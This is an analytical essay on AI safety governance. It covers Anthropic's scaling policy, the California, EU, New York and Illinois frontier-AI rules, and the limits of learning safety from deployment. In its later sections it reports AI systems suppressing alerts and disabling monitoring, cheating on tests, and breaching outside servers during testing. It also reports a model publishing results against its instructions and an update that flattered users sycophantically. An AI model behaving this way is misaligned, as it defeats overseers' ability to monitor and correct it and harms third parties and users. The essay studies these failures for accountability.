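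Anthropic decided in July that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were only maintaining a pace of research that would otherwise have fallen, because such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. But AI systems could then be doing a large share of the research, with many chances to tamper with it, while the overall pace looked normal. Anthropic has a separate category for sabotage by systems with that kind of access, but there it commits unilaterally only to reporting the models' abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk.

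### When a risk report arrives

A release does not have to wait for a risk report. Under version 3.4 Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and the text specifies that it will not do so with each new model. There are two exceptions, for which Anthropic owes a separate analysis of the individual model:

- When it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis of the new one, which may form part of the system card.
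- When it decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish.

In the second case, the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its decision about the risk, not when its staff start using the model. In both cases, Anthropic judges what counts as significant.

A model that falls under neither exception can be public for months before a report covers it. If Anthropic publishes a report on 1 January that covers its models as of 2 December, the report need not include a modest upgrade released on 3 December. The next report is due by 1 July, almost seven months after the upgrade's release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required each report to cover every model that was public when the report was published, so the longest wait was six months. Anthropic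 made the change so that it could write more thorough reports without having to add last-minute developments. Users have the system card in the meantime, but it need not contain the company's overall judgement that the benefits justify the risk.

The reports also treat unclear evidence differently from a threshold rule. A doubtful test result lowers confidence in one of the claims behind a report's argument, instead of putting the model on one side of a line. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It then lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

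This is a more honest way to describe uncertainty. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. But no stated level of doubt obliges Anthropic to stop. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

Outside review can come late too. Anthropic has to commission a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and omits information an outside researcher would need. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their objections may arrive after the board has seen the report. Anthropic says it is working towards having the review finished first.

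### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it fell behind on safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that wording. It kept the existing ASL-3 protections as a firm commitment, turned many of the stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry, and added a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic describes as non-binding.

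Anthropic's official reason is that pausing alone could leave the field to less careful rivals. Karnofsky puts more weight on the old rule's effects inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The required safeguards seemed to include protecting the weights against state-backed attackers, which he considered impossible in that time without something close to a pause, perhaps for years. Everyone involved in testing therefore knew that finding a model had crossed a threshold would be ruinous. He thinks this distorted the assessment of risk, and that Anthropic could write more candidly about danger once doing so no longer triggered consequences it thought unreasonable.

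He also thinks the original idea of a clear line was mistaken. Its designers had imagined that tests would show when a model became dangerous, early enough to act and clearly enough to persuade governments. Instead, Opus 4 entered a long grey zone in which Anthropic could not prove that the model was safe or that it was dangerous. He argues that pausing in that zone would make the company look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

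Karnofsky credits the old rule with one success, Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks. This work required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and he believes the company would not have achieved as much without a rule that demanded it. He concludes that a rule works best when its target is ambitious but within reach.

Critics replied that this defeats the purpose of a commitment. Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and some people outside the company had relied on that. If a company can rewrite a promise when it becomes hard to keep, the promise offers little protection in the cases for which people wanted it. Karnofsky answers that he always expected the policy to change a great deal, and that a voluntary pause was never its main purpose. He does wish the original had seemed less like a unilateral pledge.

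On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They think that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report conceding the risk is too high while defending the release would not have the same effect. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and older versions of the policy had an exception for competitors' conduct.

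Karnofsky's diagnosis of the incentives is convincing. A company that runs the test, interprets it and faces consequences for a bad result will be tempted to find a good one. But the company could deal with that temptation without removing the consequences, by letting someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 left that decision with Anthropic. Karnofsky's other argument, that the required safeguards were out of reach, is harder to answer, though if nobody can build a safeguard in time, that is also a reason to worry about the model.

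Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Google over Deep Think, listed the lost commitment among his complaints about Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model, as thezvi reports.

At the end of November, Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage, from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Six weeks is a substantial delay when only a few months separate the leading American companies, and it counts against the fear that Anthropic would never slow down without a pledge. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace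 the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic delayed voluntarily in November, without the public commitment to hold models back that it had made under version 2.2.

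## What evidence does the law require before release, and what may come later?

Anthropic's November delay was voluntary, but the law now limits some of the choices large developers make about safety evidence. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Under European Union rules, developers of the most capable models are expected to finish a risk assessment before putting a model on the market. None of these four jurisdictions requires government approval before a model is released.

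| Rule | Needed at release | May come later | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (from January 2026) | Published framework; summary of risk assessments and their results | Notice of a changed framework (30 days); incident reports (15 days); summaries on internal use (usually every three months) | Attorney General; the state's emergency office receives reports | $1 million per violation |
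| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | Completed risk assessment; full or interim model report | Rest of the model report (15 business days) | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published framework; transparency report | Incident reports (72 hours) | A new state office; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
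| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Transparency report; published framework from 2028 | Yearly outside audit from 2028; incident reports (72 hours) | Independent auditor; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its most demanding requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before or when they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

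The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The model has to contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

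Some of the excuses that companies gave in 2025 would not work under SB 53. Releasing a model means making it available to any third party for use, so a public preview counts as a release. Training compute determines what counts as a frontier model, so a developer can't exempt a model by saying it is behind the competition. An upgrade such as Google's to Deep Think is a harder case because it needs a new report only if it is a substantial modification, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides that.

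SB 53 leaves a bigger gap by not requiring developers to finish their tests before release. It doesn't list required tests, set a minimum testing time or define a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. A company whose framework allows it to release a model halfway through a red-teaming exercise can publish an honest summary of the first half and comply with the law.

A company can also change its framework before telling the public, because it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. If a developer relaxes a threshold on 1 March and releases a model under the new rule on 2 March, it has until 31 March to publish that rule. The transparency report is still due on 2 March, and an attentive reader might notice the change from it, but the law doesn't require the company to point it out there.

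A company does not have to publish a report when it deploys a model internally. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. If a model broke out of a test and into another company's servers, the incident might not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

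Only the Attorney General can sue for a breach, and a court can impose a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company with the full set of duties, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act sets special obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can meet those obligations by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers severe risks.

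Companies that sign the Code must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and may release it only if they judge the risks acceptable, using risk tiers they define themselves. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate the model. The Code is therefore stricter than SB 53 about unfinished tests and undefined thresholds, though the company still decides which risks are acceptable.

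The company explains its decision in a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. A company may file it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report without delay.

The interim report has to include:

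- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead;
- any material change that the model makes to the wider landscape of risks.

A company can submit the test results later, along with the sample outputs, the description of the safeguards and the outside evaluators' reports. This exception is narrow because it lets the company defer only the paperwork, not the assessment. Even so, the AI Office may have only the company's conclusion for three weeks, without the results needed to check it, while people are already using the model. The public waited about as long for Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

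The Code's benchmark of 20 business days for evaluators covers designing or adapting a test, fixing its faults, running it and analysing the results. The figure is an example, not a fixed minimum. Repeating an established automated test could reasonably take less time, and inventing a test for an unfamiliar danger could take more.

Outside evaluators are entitled to adequate time on the same basis. By this measure, METR had almost enough time with GPT-5, while the UK AI Security Institute had far too little with Claude Opus 4.6. A company that offers so little time needs a good explanation, and a planned launch date is not sufficient. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it judges the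 risk.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027. It would start a 20-day round of evaluations on 1 February, so it would need something close to the final model four weeks before release. It would confirm its framework by 15 February, two weeks before release, and file the interim report on 1 March. The full report would be due on 22 March.

The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the Code sets no separate deadline for publication. Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to fine a provider that breaches the underlying obligations up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's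 maximum penalty for one violation.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law more closely (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). As in California, developers will have to publish a transparency report before or at the time of release (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

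Negotiations over New York's RAISE Act removed a requirement for third-party audits and lowered the fines in the original bill, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). According to Hochul's office, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will share enforcement with the Attorney General. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves, and each day without one can cost them $1,000 under the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

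Illinois's AI safety law includes an audit requirement, which New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and it is the first in an American state to require such an audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied, where it fell short and why. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

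That is a real check on results that a company would rather not disclose, but it comes late. A model released in January 2027 could be in use for more than a year before an auditor examines how the company handled it. Illinois also appears to require transparency reports from January 2027, but it does not require the framework that the reports' assessments are based on until January 2028. California's law should cover most of that gap, since the same large companies already need a framework there.

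Penalties in Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can seek them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI centres on a developer's duty to follow its own framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its SB 53 framework and its public summary for the EU's Code. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI promised there to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. As Forlini reported, the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tier in any category. The Midas Project says that OpenAI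 broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the older framework, which produced Astra's Critical rating for cyber ability. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

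The newer framework only partly supports the allegation. OpenAI writes that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. But it also says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. It describes no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore has some basis for arguing that it was never obliged to have a tier in every category.

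A developer can use tiers to make a decision without publishing them, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of the results of assessments under their frameworks. If OpenAI did assign Astra a loss-of-control tier, the law seems to require it to disclose the result in some form. If it didn't, it needs to explain how it reviewed the tiers before release. "Confident" is a poor answer in either case, because one line in a system card could have settled the question.

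The omission matters least for cyberattacks. A reader who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical can guess that it belongs in the top tier, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Readers have nothing similar to guess from for loss of control, and SB 53 expressly counts a model's evasion of its developer's control among the catastrophic risks.

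OpenAI's lack of tiers for harmful manipulation may be a separate problem in Europe, because the Code requires companies to define measurable tiers for four risks, including manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring use after release addresses this risk better than testing models beforehand. That may be right, but the Code does not offer monitoring as an alternative to tiers. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, which may contain tiers that the public summary leaves out.

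The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53, and OpenAI denies it. The Midas Project cannot enforce the law itself, and its complaint is not a finding that OpenAI violated it.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July breach of Hugging Face. The two main news reports of the suit mention no claim under SB 53 and describe older, more general grounds.

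One claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and so put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. Bonta's office says the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. The state also invokes a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

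The state also claims that OpenAI's safety assurances misled the public. Bonta contrasts these assurances with models that he alleges ignore instructions, cheat on tasks, hide their misbehaviour from monitors and attack third parties. He cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

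The state's case may depend largely on which assurances it can cite. A promise to take safety seriously is nearly impossible to prove false, but a statement that a particular test environment was secure could be checked against what happened there. OpenAI's disclosures could help either side, because they suggest that the company was open about its failures after the fact but are also evidence that earlier assurances were too strong.

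OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the incident, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta's office. The office, which served a subpoena in September, says the company has not answered its detailed questions. The fact that other labs have the same problem may be relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people.

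The state filed its complaint on 16 November, and no court had tested the allegations when the Associated Press reported the suit the next day.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. That could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation, which may be one reason to use older, general laws. Another may be that the July incident happened during testing, when SB 53 requires no public report. The general laws also hold OpenAI to a standard it did not write.

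### Should developers write their own standard?

The best argument for letting developers design their own risk management is that they know the most about their models. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, and twelve co-authors led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defend SB 53 on this basis. Under this approach, companies disclose the evidence behind their risk management, and public bodies verify their claims. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write stricter rules.

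Anthropic's repeated revisions of its threshold for automated AI research show the value of that flexibility. If a legislature had written the February version into law, by summer it would have been enforcing a definition that Anthropic had abandoned. Once a company publishes a rule, SB 53 lets the state enforce what had been a voluntary promise.

This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise as little as possible. OpenAI faces an allegation about missing tiers because it published tiers. A rival that described its approach in general terms would have given the Midas Project much less to check. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that regrets a strict rule can also rewrite it if it gives a justification within 30 days.

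Ziosi and her co-authors would answer that companies accept verification in return. But they concede that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, has to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and has no adequate response yet to AI that fully automates AI research. Those are large gaps in a scheme that depends on checking. Some contributors have since taken jobs with a stake in the outcome. One co-author has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another co-author works at the state emergency office that receives the companies' reports. This makes their concessions more persuasive, because none of those employers obviously gains from them.

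On the evidence so far, self-written standards are a reasonable way to begin, but only if somebody outside the company can object when a standard is too weak. An Illinois auditor will be able to report that a company skipped a test it promised in its framework, but has no clear mandate to say that the company should have promised a harder one. California could fix part of this problem by adopting the EU Code's rule requiring measurable tiers for each severe risk, including at least one that the model about to be released has not reached.

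## Can use after release supply the missing evidence?

California lets a company release a model before it has finished testing. Companies justify early release by arguing that some faults appear only when people use a model. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, often to a small group first, watches how people use it, and improves its safeguards before releasing the next one.

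### From GPT-2 to long-running agents

OpenAI tried an early form of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. It released the model in four sizes over nine months because it was worried about malicious use. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI called this staged release and said the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

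When OpenAI released the third size of GPT-2 in August, it said that a research partner's findings, or malicious use of that version, could change its plan for the largest one. The findings were mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, though the company had said in August that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. But readers in a Cornell survey rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the previous model's, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. OpenAI released the largest model, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledging that it could not be aware of every threat.

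The nine months produced useful research. But OpenAI had named the kinds of evidence that might stop the release without saying how much would be enough, so it's hard to say what the propaganda result should have changed.

The best support for learning from use comes from GPT-3. OpenAI began giving developers access to it in June 2020 through its own servers, which let the company watch for abuse and cut people off. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it reported stopping hundreds of people trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers, because earlier influence campaigns had relied on people writing long articles. A pilot study found that the limit had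 little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. A laboratory test designed around OpenAI's original concern would probably have missed this.

OpenAI gave a fuller defence in early 2025. *How we think about safety and alignment* argued that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the cognitive tasks a person can, to arrive in a sudden leap. Developers could then prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI said it had done when it initially refused to release GPT-2. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which would teach developers how to make the next one safe. Releasing them would also give society time to adapt and let people enjoy the benefits.

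Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. The documents from 2019 support his complaint. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and studied the results of each, which is much closer to iterative deployment than to the caution that the company now contrasts with iterative deployment.

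The blogger thezvi supports releasing models this way for now, given proper precautions. But in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he disputes the assumption that progress will be smooth. A safeguard that works on one model may fail on the next, just when the new model's abilities make a failure more dangerous. He thinks iterative deployment works only if developers also use it to figure out when to stop. OpenAI partly agrees, and its post describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

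He also argues that the main effect of releasing ChatGPT was to set off a surge of spending on AI. This is a problem for the claim about society. People can get used to today's models by using them, but if each release speeds up the industry, they have less time to adjust before the next release.

By July 2026, OpenAI was applying the same reasoning to AI agents that work unsupervised for hours or days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argued that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so testing had to be combined with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause.

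### A fault that use exposed

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

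In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company began adding such tests and promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch.

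Iterative deployment is supposed to let developers find and reverse a fault within days. But OpenAI already had some of the evidence before the launch. A few of its expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and the company overruled them because its other results were good.

Those results included a trial with a small number of real users, who liked the update. This first evidence from real use was misleading because people often enjoy flattery. Approval ratings are good at detecting faults that annoy users, but someone has to look for faults that please users while harming them.

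### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p, and that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, we look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, known as the rule of three, means that after n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

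A million conversations without a failure therefore don't rule out a rate of 3 failures per million. For a service that handles a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day, though the real number may be zero.

The arithmetic is also a reason for developers to release. At a billion conversations a day, three days without a failure would lower the bound on the failure rate to one a day, and no laboratory could run a test of that size. But users would be the test subjects, and if the true rate were 3 per million conversations, about 9,000 failures would occur in those three days.

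Rare harms take far longer to measure when each trial is slow. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

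That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the same method would require about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. An estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths involving the cars, so safer cars would have to drive even farther to produce it.

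RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* also argues against waiting, on the grounds that cars in widespread use would cover more miles, learn faster and become safer sooner. This benefit is a reason to accept some uncertainty about safety, but it isn't evidence that the cars are already safe.

### The limits of testing software

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before anyone raised it about chatbots. Critical systems in civil aircraft are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from operation alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single system.

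*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining ones take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In tests of one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from about 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total testing needed rose almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

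A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. They added that nobody knew how to use a program's record in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and judged that their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate far more use, but this raised doubts about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that checked the results could be trusted. They argued that the limit varies between systems because it depends on the evidence people can collect about each one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) accordingly combines test results with evidence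 from design and verification.

When no one can demonstrate that a system meets a safety requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options. People can use the system with limited confidence in its safety, not use it, or openly accept a less demanding requirement, at least at first. Littlewood and Strigini regard the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. An AI developer that promises to learn from use is usually choosing the first option, or accepting a less demanding requirement without openly deciding to.

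### Why the rule is too generous for AI

The rule of three assumes independent trials, an unchanging system, stable use and failures that someone notices. AI products often violate these assumptions, usually in ways that make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. The table uses invented figures to show how much this could weaken the evidence from a million clean conversations.

| Situation | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a day at a billion conversations |
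|---|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| The developer replaced the model halfway through | 6 per million | 6,000 |
| Monitoring catches only one failure in ten | 30 per million | 30,000 |
| The conversations fall into 1,000 groups, with the same result throughout each group | 3,000 per million | 3 million |

The last row is about independence. If thousands of people ask for help with the same homework, their conversations are close to a single test repeated many times. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a nuclear plant's safety system and finds that ignoring this can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". It develops a method that builds doubt about independence into the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako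 and Zhao, 2022) finds that a record with no failures can inspire less confidence than a record with a few. One plausible reason is that a long run without failures may mean that the tests keep repeating similar safe cases.

Developers also keep changing their models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, and the sycophantic update had a different failure rate from the version before it. Some of the old evidence carries over if an update is small, but OpenAI concluded from the sycophantic update that there is no such thing as a small launch.

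People may start using a model differently even if the model stays the same. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less often a year earlier. A clean record from a period when most users wanted help with code or essays would have been weak evidence of how the model treated someone in distress.

Attackers cause a more serious problem because they deliberately look for failures. An undiscovered jailbreak causes no failures in a million ordinary conversations, but once someone publishes it, anyone can use it as often as they like. The rule of three can't bound this risk because the failure rate depends on what attackers know and want.

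Finally, a developer can learn only from the failures it notices. OpenAI detected hundreds of people misusing GPT-3, but in 2022 it was still asking what kinds of incident it might be missing. Someone who gets a model's help with a weapon has good reason to hide it, and the harm may appear months later without a visible link to the model.

Learning from failures also requires that the failures be tolerable. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but nobody can reverse an epidemic or recall downloaded weights. Iterative deployment is a sensible way to improve a product when its faults are ordinary, but when they are catastrophic, the first informative failure may be the disaster that the safety evidence was supposed to prevent.

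### When the first users are the company's own staff

A developer can learn from use before public release by letting its own staff use the model first. OpenAI did this in 2026 with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not anticipated, including publishing results outside the company despite instructions to share them only internally. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately.

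When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the failures it had seen, but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because the replay used a small set of situations in which the model had already misbehaved.

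OpenAI did not tell the public about the publishing incident until at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. By then, OpenAI had celebrated the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning the misbehaviour.

Internal use can also harm outsiders. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, METR wrote that thieves could steal a model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended. The usual testing shortly before public release does little to prevent any of these, because by then the company already has the model and may be using it. METR still considers such testing necessary, but it also wants companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to monitor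 their own use more closely.

Eighteen months later, the breach of Hugging Face gave a concrete example. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. Testers have good reason to remove these, since they need to know what a model can do without them. But removing them was safe for outsiders only if the test environment was isolated, as OpenAI assumed it was.

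OpenAI learned from the breach that the environment was not isolated, and that keeping a model from the public had not protected the public from it. A single breach was enough to disprove the assumption of isolation, which years without a breach could not have proved. OpenAI also learned that the models had cheated, so their results could not be taken as a straightforward measure of ability.

Discovering this with two unreleased models was better than discovering it later with stronger ones, as a defender of iterative deployment could argue, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aircraft falling during a test flight on people who weren't passengers. The breach led to California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

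OpenAI published its account of the long-running model one day before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The two cases involved different tests and safeguards, so the breach does not disprove what OpenAI said about the long-running model. But they illustrate Littlewood and Strigini's warning about environments, because OpenAI learned little about a test without guardrails from several good weeks under close monitoring.

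### Does delaying public release leave the main risk in place?

If models can do harm before release, holding them back from the public may achieve less than it seems to. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on the AI Futures notes blog, goes further and recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

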